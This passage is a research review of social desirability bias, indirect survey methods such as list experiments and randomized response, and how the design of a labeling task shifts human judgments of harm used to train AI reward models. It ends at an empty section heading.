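People sometimes give false answers that make them look good. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus called this impression management when they know the answer is false and self-deception when they believe it. A labeler who finds an output harmless but flags it to avoid looking careless to a reviewer is managing an impression. Another labeler may come to see the same output as harmful because they take pride in being careful. Privacy can remove the first labeler's reason for flagging the output, but not the second's.

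Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish three motives for hiding an answer: to protect material interests such as a job, to protect one's image in the eyes of others, and to protect one's self-image. Only the last motive can still affect people who are certain that nobody else will see their answers.

Psychologists have long tried to identify the people most prone to social desirability bias. In 1960, Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published a scale of 33 true-or-false statements about rare virtues and common faults, such as gossiping. People who claim the virtues and deny the faults score high. Paulhus later separated two components of this bias, self-deception and impression management, and found that answering publicly instead of anonymously raised impression management scores more.

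A high score doesn't show that any particular answer is false. Some people are unusually courteous, and the scale cannot distinguish them from people who pretend to be. A stable trait also cannot explain why the same person is frank about one topic and guarded about another. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, interpret differences in scores as differences in what people believe about their audience. *The Interdependence of Determinants for the Strength and Direction of Social Desirability* (2007), an article on surveys of racial attitudes, treats a strong need for approval as only one of three conditions necessary for social desirability bias. The others are a lack of privacy and a clear idea of which answer is desirable, and a personality scale measures neither.

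The scales are more useful for finding people whose answers depend on how a question is put. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a survey in which a forgiving introduction had no overall effect on how much sexual media people said they used, but led those with high scores to report more. A safety team could test whether high scorers flag more outputs than other labelers. But discarding their labels would be a mistake, since some of them are simply conscientious.

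### What changes when the interviewer leaves

People usually give less flattering answers when they fill in a form by themselves than when an interviewer questions them. ICMA's *Social Desirability Bias and Mode Effect* reports a comparison by the Pew Research Center in which satisfaction with family life was 18 percentage points higher among telephone respondents than among web respondents. But without a record to check against, we can't tell from such a gap which answers were closer to the truth. The two methods may also reach different people. If graduates with poor grades are more likely to hang up on an interviewer, telephone respondents will report better grades even if nobody lies.

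Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, randomly assigned recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone voice or a web form. They asked about creditable and embarrassing parts of the graduates' academic past and checked the answers against transcripts. The web form produced more admissions than the interviewer and more accurate answers, so the extra admissions were not just noise. The automated voice came in between.

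In a Norwegian experiment cited by Bursztyn and colleagues, removing the interviewer eliminated only about a third of false claims to have voted. After the 2019 local elections, 4.2 percent of people interviewed by telephone falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8 percent of those who answered online. Just 0.3 percent in either group wrongly said they had not voted. The false claims that remained online could come from self-image, faulty memory or doubts about anonymity.

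Labelers who work through a website already have more privacy than people interviewed by telephone, so the large gaps found with telephone interviews are a poor guide to their behavior. But their privacy is incomplete, since even MTurk's worker codes, which looked anonymous, turned out to reveal personal information.

### Hiding one answer in a count

A list experiment gives people a way to admit something without anyone knowing that they have. Researchers show one random group a list of ordinary statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many of the statements apply to them. Then

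estimated share = average count with the sensitive item − average count without it

EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* gives an example from a 1997 study of racial prejudice. The ordinary list named three things that might make people angry: a higher gasoline tax, million-dollar contracts for athletes and companies that pollute. The longer list added a black family moving in next door. The average counts were 1.95 and 2.37, which implies that the fourth item would upset 42 percent of respondents.

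The estimate is valid only if the extra item doesn't change how people answer the others and people count it honestly. The count also reveals every answer of anyone to whom all or none of the statements apply, so researchers usually include one statement that nearly everyone accepts and one that nearly everyone rejects.

The cost of this privacy is noise. Blair and colleagues give the variance of the estimate, with half of N people in each group, as

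variance = [π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1)

Here π is the true share, V is the variance of the ordinary count, and C is the covariance between that count and the sensitive item. With 2,000 people, a true share of 50 percent and values typical of past studies (V = 0.75 and C = 0.025), the standard error is 4.1 percentage points. A direct question would have a standard error of 1.1 points, so the list experiment has about 14 times the variance and would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question asked of 2,000. A double list experiment, in which everyone sees two lists and the sensitive item appears on one of them, cuts the variance roughly in half.

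A biased direct question can therefore give a more accurate estimate than an unbiased list experiment. *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* gives corrected figures showing that a list experiment with 1,000 people produces the better estimate only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points. Detecting the bias is harder, since with 1,000 people it must exceed 16 points for a comparison of the two methods to have an 80 percent chance of finding it.

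### Hiding one answer behind chance

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed an older method, randomized response, in 1965. Each person privately uses a spinner or a similar device. With probability p it selects the statement "I have done this", and otherwise it selects "I have not done this". The person says only whether the selected statement is true, and the researcher never learns which one it was. If π is the true share, the share of people who answer "true" should be

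observed share = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the estimate:

true share = (observed share + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

Suppose p is 0.7 and 30 percent of people have done the thing in question. The observed share is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the formula gives (0.42 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.30. With 1,000 people, a direct question answered honestly would have a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. With randomized response, the standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 1,000) / 0.4, or about 3.9 points. Matching the direct question's precision would take more than 7,000 people.

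As p approaches 0.5, each answer reveals less about the respondent, but the estimate of the true share becomes less precise. At exactly 0.5, the answers contain no information about the true share, so the formula divides by zero.

Many researchers now use a simpler version with forced answers. In a Nigerian survey described by EGAP, people rolled a die where the interviewer couldn't see it. They said "no" if they rolled a 1, "yes" if they rolled a 6, and otherwise told the truth about whether they had known any militants. One-sixth of people say "yes" because of the die and two-thirds answer honestly, so researchers estimate the share who had known militants by subtracting 1/6 from the share who said "yes" and dividing the result by 2/3.

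### How large the hidden part is

Blair and colleagues collected all the list experiments they could find up to the end of 2017, published or not. They compared the results with answers to direct questions in 264 cases where the original researchers had expected people to hide or exaggerate something. The table gives the direct answer minus the list estimate in percentage points, so a negative number means people admitted to less when asked directly.

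| Topic | Expected bias | Average gap | 95% interval for the average | 95% range for a new setting | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling one's vote | Hiding | −8 | −13 to −4 | −25 to 8 | 19 |
| Voting | Exaggerating | 7 | −1 to 14 | −12 to 26 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Hiding | 4 | −2 to 9 | −5 to 12 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Hiding | −1 | −7 to 4 | −12 to 9 | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Hiding | −1 | −8 to 6 | −22 to 20 | 16 |
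| Favorable views of gay and lesbian people | Exaggerating | −2 | −19 to 14 | −31 to 27 | 5 |
| Support for an authoritarian regime | Exaggerating | 14 | 7 to 21 | −14 to 42 | 21 |
| Opposition to an authoritarian regime | Hiding | −8 | −16 to 0 | −31 to 16 | 13 |
| All topics | Hiding | −4 | −5 to −2 | −26 to 19 | 196 |
| All topics | Exaggerating | 12 | 8 to 15 | −13 to 36 | 68 |

Most of the average biases are smaller than the experimenters had feared. The results on prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues, who had expected people to hide it. Noise could still conceal a modest bias in answers about prejudice, and Blair and colleagues conclude only that average biases of 10 or 15 points are unlikely on most topics. The ranges for a new setting are too wide to use any of these averages to correct answers to a different question, let alone judgments about a chatbot.

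They explain the differences by arguing that bias depends on whose opinion respondents care about. Answers should be honest unless four conditions hold: respondents have someone in mind (possibly themselves), they believe this person could learn or guess their answer, they believe the person prefers a particular answer, and they expect a different answer to have bad consequences. All four are plausible under a dictatorship, since the government may obtain the answers and punish disloyalty. This account is broader than social desirability because it covers fear of punishment and the wish to please an interviewer as well as the wish to look decent.

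In a survey after Kenya's 2007 election, people apparently found it easier to admit that a politician or party had given them money than to admit that the money had influenced their vote. Direct questions and a list experiment gave similar estimates of how many people had received money, but the list experiment gave a clearly higher estimate of how many had been influenced by it.

Nobody has tested this theory on safety labelers, but it suggests what to look for. Labelers have an audience, the requester, who can read every label. Projects will differ in whether labelers think the requester prefers flags and whether they expect to lose work by disagreeing. Labelers may also disagree about what the requester wants, so some may flag more outputs to look responsible while others flag fewer to avoid looking prudish.

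### Do the indirect methods find the truth?

Researchers often take a higher rate of admissions as a sign that a method works, but confusion can raise the rate too. Suppose 5 percent of people have done something and none of them would hide it from the researcher. In a list experiment with three ordinary statements, 20 percent of the sample pick a number at random instead of counting. Their answers average 1.5 on the short list and 2 on the long one, and the difference of 0.5 implies a rate of 50 percent. The overall estimate is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14 percent, nearly three times the true rate.

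Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that had checked list experiments against individual records, and the method did worse than direct questions in both. In the Ugandan tax study, about 18 percent of the evasion that the list method found was false, compared with 5 percent for direct questions. Kuhn and Vivyan (2022) found that list experiments measured voting less accurately than direct questions in Britain and New Zealand, apparently because some people gave a plausible number without counting the items that applied to them.

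The best-known evidence for indirect methods comes from Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), who asked Mississippi voters about a 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion amendment and compared their answers with the official result. Direct questions substantially underestimated the vote against the amendment. The indirect methods came closer, and randomized response was among the most accurate. This is a stronger test than counting how many people admit to something sensitive, but because it compared only vote totals, people who wrongly reported a "no" vote could have canceled out people who hid one.

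John and colleagues (2018) obtained much worse results with randomized response. In several experiments they knew how many people had cheated or lied, and the method sometimes produced lower and less accurate estimates than asking directly. They attribute this to innocent people not wanting to give an answer that looks like a confession, even when the instructions require it. Suppose a coin tells half of the respondents to say "yes" and the other half to answer truthfully, 10 percent of people are guilty, and a quarter of the innocent people who should say "yes" refuse. The share of "yes" answers falls from 55 to about 44 percent, and the estimated share of guilty people becomes −12.5 percent. John and colleagues did get negative estimates in some experiments.

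People can also understand the procedure without trusting it. In experiments by Coutts and Jann (2011), at least 79 percent of participants said they had completely understood the randomized response instructions, but fewer than 23 percent trusted the technique to provide full anonymity. A gap between direct and indirect answers may come from concealment, confusion or distrust, so these studies don't support treating an indirect estimate as the truth.

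### What people hide about using AI

Researchers have also used these methods to ask about AI use, a setting closer to labeling. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed 1,386 undergraduates in Vietnam in May 2023. When asked directly, 9.6 percent said they had used ChatGPT to cheat, but the estimate from a list experiment was 23.7 percent. Both methods gave about 22 percent for the share who intended to cheat in the future.

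Random counting is unlikely to explain the gap for past cheating. About a third of the students would have had to guess on the list but answer the direct question properly, and such guessing should also have raised the estimate for future cheating. Perhaps students felt that a past offense was more punishable than a vague plan. But the standard error of each gap is about 7 points, so chance may explain part of the difference between the gaps for past and future cheating.

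*Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) surveyed 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60 percent said they used AI, while their answers about peers implied a rate of about 90 percent. According to University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, students in a follow-up survey attributed the gap largely to shame and the fear of seeming incompetent. That makes underreporting plausible but doesn't establish its size, because students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI. In that case, the true rate lies between the two figures. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggested that employees might exaggerate their use if their employers want them to use AI, and Imas agreed that context matters.

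The best evidence on paid online workers comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. In July 2026 they asked 2,500 Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. The share was 11.3 percent among those asked directly and 14.2 percent in a double list experiment. The difference was not statistically significant, so there was no clear sign that people were hiding AI use, though the study could easily have missed a bias of a few points.

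The researchers also examined the chat histories of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had agreed to share their records. Of these, 68.4 percent had used it on at least one study. About 63 percent of the survey sample were also weekly users. If they behaved like the 408, at least 43 percent of the whole sample had used AI on a study, three times the list estimate.

Some of them may have forgotten a single use from years before or not have thought of it as help, so it doesn't follow that most of them lied. The observed workers had made an average of about 1,700 submissions each, and AI had helped with only 1 percent of all submissions. The people who shared their histories may also have differed from the rest, and the software that classified their chats made some mistakes. Although a list experiment can keep a respondent's answer secret, it can't recover something the respondent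 has forgotten.

In a smaller comparison, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, asked participants in a privacy survey whether they had used a language model to answer it, and also recorded their typing and pasting. Nobody on Prolific admitted it, although up to a tenth of the answers looked suspicious. On MTurk, 38.8 percent admitted it, but signs of use appeared in more than 80 percent of cases. Xu and Malkin could not confirm which answers came from a model, but the gap on MTurk is large enough to suggest that people were hiding their use.

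Workers have some reason to hide their use of AI. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers said they had noticed AI-written answers in their own studies. About 39 percent of those 44 had rejected such work, and the same proportion had blocked the workers. Only nine had ever had a worker volunteer that they used AI. The risk of being penalized seems small on Prolific, since researchers paid for 99.6 percent of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified, but workers may not know that.

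### Why a group rate is not a label

Indirect methods make individual answers uninformative, so only the average over many people is useful. If someone reports that two of four statements apply, nobody can tell whether the sensitive one is among them. In the Warner example above, a person who answers "true" has a 50 percent chance of having done the thing in question, and a person who answers "false" still has a 16 percent chance.

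Safety annotation needs a judgment on each output, but a list experiment estimates only an overall rate. Suppose labelers directly flag 40 percent of a batch as harmful, and a sound list experiment shows that they privately consider only 32 percent harmful. The team would know that the overall rate is 8 points too high but not which flags to remove, so a reward model trained on the labels would still learn from the mistaken ones. Estimating how labelers privately judge each output would require a separate list experiment for each one. With 2,000 people per output, a batch of 10,000 outputs would take 20 million answers, and each estimate would still have a standard error of about 4 points.

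Blair and colleagues assume that each person has one true answer, which they either report or hide. That is reasonable for whether someone voted, but labelers often form an opinion about harm only when they see the question. If the wish to look responsible influences that opinion, they will count the output as harmful on a secret list too, and a larger sample would not solve this.

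## How much does the design of a labeling task change judgments of harm?

Changes in task design have reversed the results of studies on moral judgment and altered which posts labelers mark as hateful. It is harder to tell whether a given difference comes from the framing, from a hint about what the requester wants, or from people answering differently when asked a second time.

### One question, many designs

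For *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), Landy, Jia and colleagues had 15 research teams design studies of the same five questions about moral judgment, negotiation and implicit cognition (mental processes that people may be unaware of). Up to 13 teams worked on each question, without knowing how the original researchers had studied it or what they had found. Landy and colleagues then randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants to one team's version of each study.

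For four of the five questions, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even the question with the narrowest range had estimates from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations. That 0.63 SD range is about as wide as the average gap that de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth found between people asked, as a favor, to give high answers and people asked to give low ones. The comparison is loose, because the range is between the two most extreme designs and includes some sampling error, but the choice of design can matter as much as openly asking for a particular answer.

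Participants were randomly assigned to versions, so differences between them can't explain these results. Differences in the design teams' skill can't either, since almost none of the variation depended on which team had designed the materials. Other scientists who saw only the materials and sample sizes could partly predict the results, even when the versions tested the same question. A safety team might therefore learn something by asking outsiders how a draft labeling task is likely to skew the answers.

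Each team designed its study from scratch, so the experiment shows how much a complete redesign can change results. Rewording a question may change them much less. Landy and colleagues note that researchers who think moral judgment is intuitive tend to use short, emotional scenarios, while those who think it rests on reasoning prefer complicated conflicts of values. Each team could also have hinted at its expectations in its materials, so the differences may include demand effects as well as framing. A safety team that writes a single harm question can't tell where its result falls in the range that other reasonable designs would produce.

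### Screens and item order

Experiments on labeling have tested much smaller changes. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports two studies in which people judged whether statements were hateful or offensive. In one, some labelers answered the classification questions on one screen and others on two. The labels differed significantly between these groups, and also by the labelers' first language. In the other, labelers became slightly but significantly less likely to mark statements as hateful or offensive as they worked through the task.

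In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned labelers to five versions of a hate speech task and trained a language model on the labels from each version. The share of posts marked as hateful or offensive differed between versions, and so did the models' predictions.

The effect of splitting the screen comes closest of all the labeling results to isolating the effect of framing. Labelers can't tell from a second screen whether the requester wants more flags or fewer. Some might infer that a question with its own screen is more important, but this is a much weaker cue than a stated goal or one-sided examples.

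Labelers' judgments may have declined over the course of the task because they got tired, grew used to offensive language, or started comparing each statement with worse ones they had already seen. Demand is an unlikely explanation, because if the task had mainly taught labelers that the requester was looking for hate speech, they should have flagged more statements as they went on.

A small decline can still mislead a team that compares two models. If everyone labels one model's outputs first and the other's second, the second model will look slightly safer. Shuffling the outputs separately for each labeler would help, but hiring more labelers would not.

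### Whose standard should the labeler apply?

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes descriptive guidelines, which invite labelers to give their own view, from prescriptive guidelines, which ask them to apply the requester's standard. A descriptive guideline might be "How harmful do you find this request?", and a prescriptive one might be "Mark the request as harmful if a full answer would explain how to commit a crime." When labelers disagree on the first, the requester learns that people see harm differently. Disagreement on the second means that someone has made a mistake or that the rule is unclear. Beck similarly separates tasks that have a true label from those in which disagreement is part of what the requester wants to learn.

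*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used descriptive guidelines, which let participants judge harm by their own values. In the study, 100 people on Prolific rated the harm of 150 chatbot requests on a scale from 0 to 100. The guidelines gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a question about trafficking children across borders as an example of 100. Anthropic's instruction to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, by contrast, was prescriptive.

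Even descriptive guidelines influence the answers. A rating of 60 in PluriHarms is on a scale that ends at child trafficking, and people would probably give higher numbers if the scale ended at shoplifting. That would be a framing effect, because the example defines the scale without revealing which requests the researchers want people to condemn. Li and colleagues found that features of the requests explained 27 percent of the variation in ratings, while the participants' measured traits explained only 2 percent, or 7 percent with combinations of traits included. But everyone did the same task, so these figures don't measure how much a different design would have changed the ratings.

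The type of guideline also determines what counts as a demand effect. Annotators are supposed to follow the requester's view under a prescriptive guideline, but doing so distorts the labels when a descriptive guideline asks for their own opinion. Guidelines that mix the two types cause the most trouble. For example, a guideline might ask for an honest opinion after a series of worked examples in which refusals are always preferred. The resulting labels don't reflect independent opinions or a written rule.

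Even when the rule is fixed, judgments depend on whether labelers report facts or decide if the rule was broken. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked some people whether certain features were present, such as a dog that looked aggressive, and asked others whether the same item broke a rule against those features. The factual answers implied more violations than people reported when asked directly. People seem to be more lenient when they know they are judging a violation.

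For harm labeling, this suggests that a checklist ("Does the answer name a poisonous gas?") could produce a higher harm rate than a direct question about harm. Social desirability may contribute to the difference in addition to framing, because judging whether an answer is harmful has more obvious consequences than reporting what it contains, and makes the labeler look strict or lenient.

### Scoring answers singly or choosing between them

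Developers usually train reward models on choices between two answers, partly because they think people find choosing easier than scoring. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this with 33 students in a graduate computer science course. The students labeled 720 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's preference data, half from the helpfulness portion and half from the harmlessness portion. In one format, they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers and chose the better one or neither. Two students labeled each item, and each student labeled the same items in both formats, at different times and in a different order.

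The researchers worked out which answer each student's scores favored and compared this with the student's direct choice. The two matched in 60 percent of cases. In another 28 percent, the student had no preference in one format but favored an answer in the other. In the remaining 12 percent, the student favored one answer when scoring and the other when choosing.

For comparison, two different students who both made direct choices gave exactly the same answer 59 percent of the time. After correcting for chance, students agreed with themselves across formats somewhat better than they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.50 against 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Still, changing the format made a student's answers differ nearly as much as two students' answers differed from each other.

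Students agreed with one another no more when choosing (0.43) than when scoring (0.48), measured using the full scores and the strength of each preference. Only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format did so in the other, so a team that throws out contested items would throw out mostly different ones depending on the format.

Demand effects are unlikely to explain much of this, because the requester and the deliberately general instructions were the same in both formats. But nobody repeated the task in the same format, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed anyway. The students also judged overall quality, in which harm was only one consideration. The experiment is good evidence that scores and choices are not interchangeable, but it doesn't measure how much the format changes judgments of harm.

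### Do labelers have an opinion to report?

This variation may mean that some labelers have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues sort labelers' answers into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. A constructed preference is one the labeler forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A measurement artifact comes from confusion or inattention. A genuine preference reflects a real attitude, which should stay fairly stable over time and across equivalent wordings.

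They looked for these types in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which someone rated exactly the same prompt and reply more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54.

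Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings, because the researchers examined only inconsistent ones. The classification also relied heavily on the prompt's topic. The researchers treated ratings of greetings as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to prefer one score over another, but a labeler might have cared about warmth one day and usefulness the next. The surrounding conversation could also have differed.

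The wider estimates of inconsistency are less reliable. In the main analysis of PRISM, people's scores were inconsistent on 20 percent of 683 pairs of similar prompts. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, they were inconsistent on 55 percent of 43,933 pairs. The rate in that check stays between 54 and 55 percent whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. If differences in wording caused the inconsistency, the rate should fall as the prompts become more alike. The more likely explanation is that identical prompts often received different replies, and people were rating the replies.

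The version published in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, replaces a misleading statistic. Earlier drafts reported the share of people with at least one inconsistent pair, which was 91 percent in PluriHarms and 27 percent in PRISM. Almost anyone who rates enough pairs will be inconsistent at least once, so the published version reports the typical person's rate of inconsistency instead. By that measure, PRISM is higher, at 56 percent compared with 37 percent in PluriHarms.

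### Are the reworded requests really equivalent?

The most direct test of wording uses PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues searched its 150 requests for similar ones and found seven pairs. They judged that in four of these pairs one request was more harmful than the other, and that the remaining three pairs were equivalent. Across those three, 16.7 percent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. The pooled figure hides large differences between the pairs:

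| Subject of the two requests | People | Average harm rating of each wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Leaving out the Goldman Sachs pair raises the pooled figure from 16.7 to 23 percent. With only three pairs, the result depends on which requests happened to be in the dataset, so it can't serve as a general rate for harm labeling.

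The pairs are also probably not equivalent. One Goldman Sachs request asks which degrees senior executives usually hold, and the other asks where the chief executive went to college, though both are so harmless that people had little reason to rate them far apart. One app request asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps. The first reactor request mentions ignoring alarms, and the second mentions maximizing power output, which some people may have taken for an engineering problem.

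The way Li and colleagues built PluriHarms strengthens this doubt. They had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, keeping the topic the same while raising the risk step by step, partly by making the request more specific. They kept up to two versions of each original in the final set, so two similar requests may be versions the model wrote to differ in harm. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single researcher judged the pairs and that others might disagree.

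Even if the pairs were equivalent, we would need to know how much people's ratings vary when the wording stays the same. We can't estimate this from PluriHarms, because nobody rated the same request twice. Suppose one person's repeated ratings of a request had an SD of 15 points. The difference between two ratings would then have an SD of about 21 points, and 16 percent of the differences would exceed 30 points. Ordinary inconsistency of that size would produce the reported figure even if wording had no effect.

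The averages are more informative. For the Goldman Sachs and app requests, the two wordings received almost the same average rating, so individual differences largely canceled out. The average shifted substantially only for the reactor requests, by 15 points. This shift could be a strong framing effect or a reasonable response to a difference in meaning. It is unlikely to be a demand effect, since both requests appeared in the same task under the same instructions.

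Ghafouri and colleagues also asked 15 people to rate how harmful two requests were, each worded two ways. The mean ratings of the two wordings differed by an average of 17.7 points across the two requests, but the difference was statistically significant for only one request. These results suggest that wording matters, but the survey was too small to show how much.

### Why the flipped majorities are hard to interpret

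The 18.6 percent of harm verdicts that flipped without the inconsistent labelers may sound as though careless people had distorted nearly a fifth of them. But Ghafouri and colleagues did not measure inconsistency by asking anyone the same question twice. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected if that person's ratings were grouped at random

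A ratio well below 1 means that a person rates requests on the same theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme does little to help predict their ratings.

Requests on the same theme can differ greatly in harm. Suppose one labeler rates a question about the warning signs of self-harm at 10 and a request for encouragement to self-harm at 95, while another rates both at 95. The first labeler draws a sensible distinction but will tend to look less consistent than the second, who reacts only to the topic. The second also has a higher average rating. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people with low inconsistency scores gave higher harm ratings, and they interpret this as a sign that unstable judgments are more permissive. The same pattern could also appear if some people distinguish between requests more finely than others.

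The reported figures are also larger than the effect of removing people. The 13.2-point shift is the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only half as much, about 6.6 points. Keeping only the more consistent half changes the majority verdict for 17 of the 150 requests, or 11 percent, and keeping only the other half changes it for 11 requests. The reported 18.6 percent apparently counts both sets of changes.

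Some verdicts would flip however the group was split, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests. If 52 of 100 people consider a request harmful, most people in a randomly chosen half will consider it not harmful more than a quarter of the time. A fair test would compare the 17 flips with the number in each of many random halves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering people this way would improve a reward model.

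### Defending a choice one did not make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a method called choice blindness to test how firmly labelers hold their preferences. In the original experiments, psychologists asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for preferring a face they had rejected.

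Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's preference data. After some of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. For each person, four of these pages showed the answer they had rejected. People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

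Failing to object is not the same as failing to notice, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly wrote that the answer was not the one they had chosen. The justifications fell into four groups:

| Justification after a swap | Share |
|---|---|
| Explicitly pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21% |
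| Too vague to match either answer | 35.5% |

Only the 21 percent clearly defended an answer they had rejected. More people gave reasons that fit their original choice, so they may have remembered that choice without looking closely at the answer on the page, or noticed the mismatch and kept quiet. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine of them described the manipulation in the final questionnaire but had not objected during the task.

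Wu maintains that demand characteristics can't explain the result. They probably can't explain why people invented reasons that fit the wrong answer, but they could explain why some people didn't report it. The page presented the answer as the participant's own choice and required a justification. Someone who noticed the mismatch might have blamed their own memory, not wanted to accuse the researcher of a mistake, or worried that complaining would delay payment. The 91 percent is therefore an upper limit on how often people failed to notice, and both demand effects and social desirability bias may have raised it.

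The experiment shows that people can be wrong about the reasons for their own choices, so a fluent justification is weak evidence that a labeler held a firm preference. It doesn't show that 91 percent of labels are wrong, because people made their choices before the swap, and ordinary labeling platforms don't replace anyone's answer afterwards. A more direct sign of unstable labels is that participants agreed with the original labels in Anthropic's data only 56 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent.

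Wu also examined how unstable labels affect reward models by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in part of the training data. With 10 percent of the labels swapped, a small model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap between the scores it gave to preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16 percent of the labels were swapped. For a larger model, the gap halved at about 33 percent. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a considerable loss of information.

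Errors did the most damage on pairs with similar scores. Swapping the labels of the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while swapping the 30 percent with the largest differences did much less harm. A change of wording or layout is also most likely to change people's choices when the options are close. But Wu's swaps went in both directions and mostly weakened the signal, whereas a design that consistently favored one kind of answer would bias it.

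### What is a true judgment if none existed beforehand?

The simple model of labeling error treats a label as the judgment a labeler had before the question, plus biases and noise. For some outputs, labelers probably do have such a judgment. Most people don't need a carefully worded question to decide that instructions for trafficking children are harmful. For borderline cases, Ghafouri and colleagues draw on a long tradition in psychology and political science which holds that people construct opinions from a mixture of considerations. A question about reverse-engineering an app may remind someone of criminals in one wording and of security research in another.

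One way to define a labeler's true judgment in such cases is to average their answers over a set of reasonable wordings and layouts that don't hint at what the requester wants. A labeler who would call an output harmful under three of four such versions judges it probably harmful, with a strength of 75 percent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a weak preference can be worth training on if the variation reflects legitimate considerations. It would be worth little if the answer merely depended on which option came first.

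This definition requires someone to decide which versions are reasonable, so the "true" harm rate depends partly on that decision. Using a single version is risky because, as Landy and colleagues found, different designs can point in opposite directions. When they pooled the results from all the teams, they found overall support for two of the five hypotheses and a lack of support for the other three. A safety team could reduce the risk by writing several versions of its harm question and reporting how much the results vary.

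Opposed demand treatments still work when people have no prior opinion, because any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the requests, whether they changed an existing opinion or helped create a new one. However, when people have no prior opinion, the answer that de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth call natural is natural only for the wording used, and another wording could have a different natural answer.

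With prescriptive guidelines, the correct label depends on the rule instead of the labeler's opinion. If the rule forbids step-by-step instructions for breaking into a house, an answer that contains them violates the rule even if the labeler has no opinion about them. This makes errors easier to identify, but the labels can't show whether people in general consider the answer harmful.

Consistency is a useful sign that a labeler has a stable judgment, but it can't show whether that judgment is the labeler's own. A labeler who always picks the refusal because they think the requester likes refusals will give the same answer next week and under every wording. Ghafouri and colleagues recognize that consistent answers can still be invalid, for example when someone always misreads "helpful" the same way. Demand effects and social desirability bias can also produce consistent but invalid answers,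 so a team that keeps only its most consistent labelers may keep those who are most consistently biased.

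## Do people answer differently when they know who is asking or that an AI will learn from them?

People rejected more unfair offers in a bargaining game when they knew an AI would learn from their choices. Knowing who is asking seems to matter less, at least in anonymous online surveys. None of these experiments asked people to judge harm, so their implications for safety annotation depend on why people changed their behavior.

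### Teaching an AI to share money

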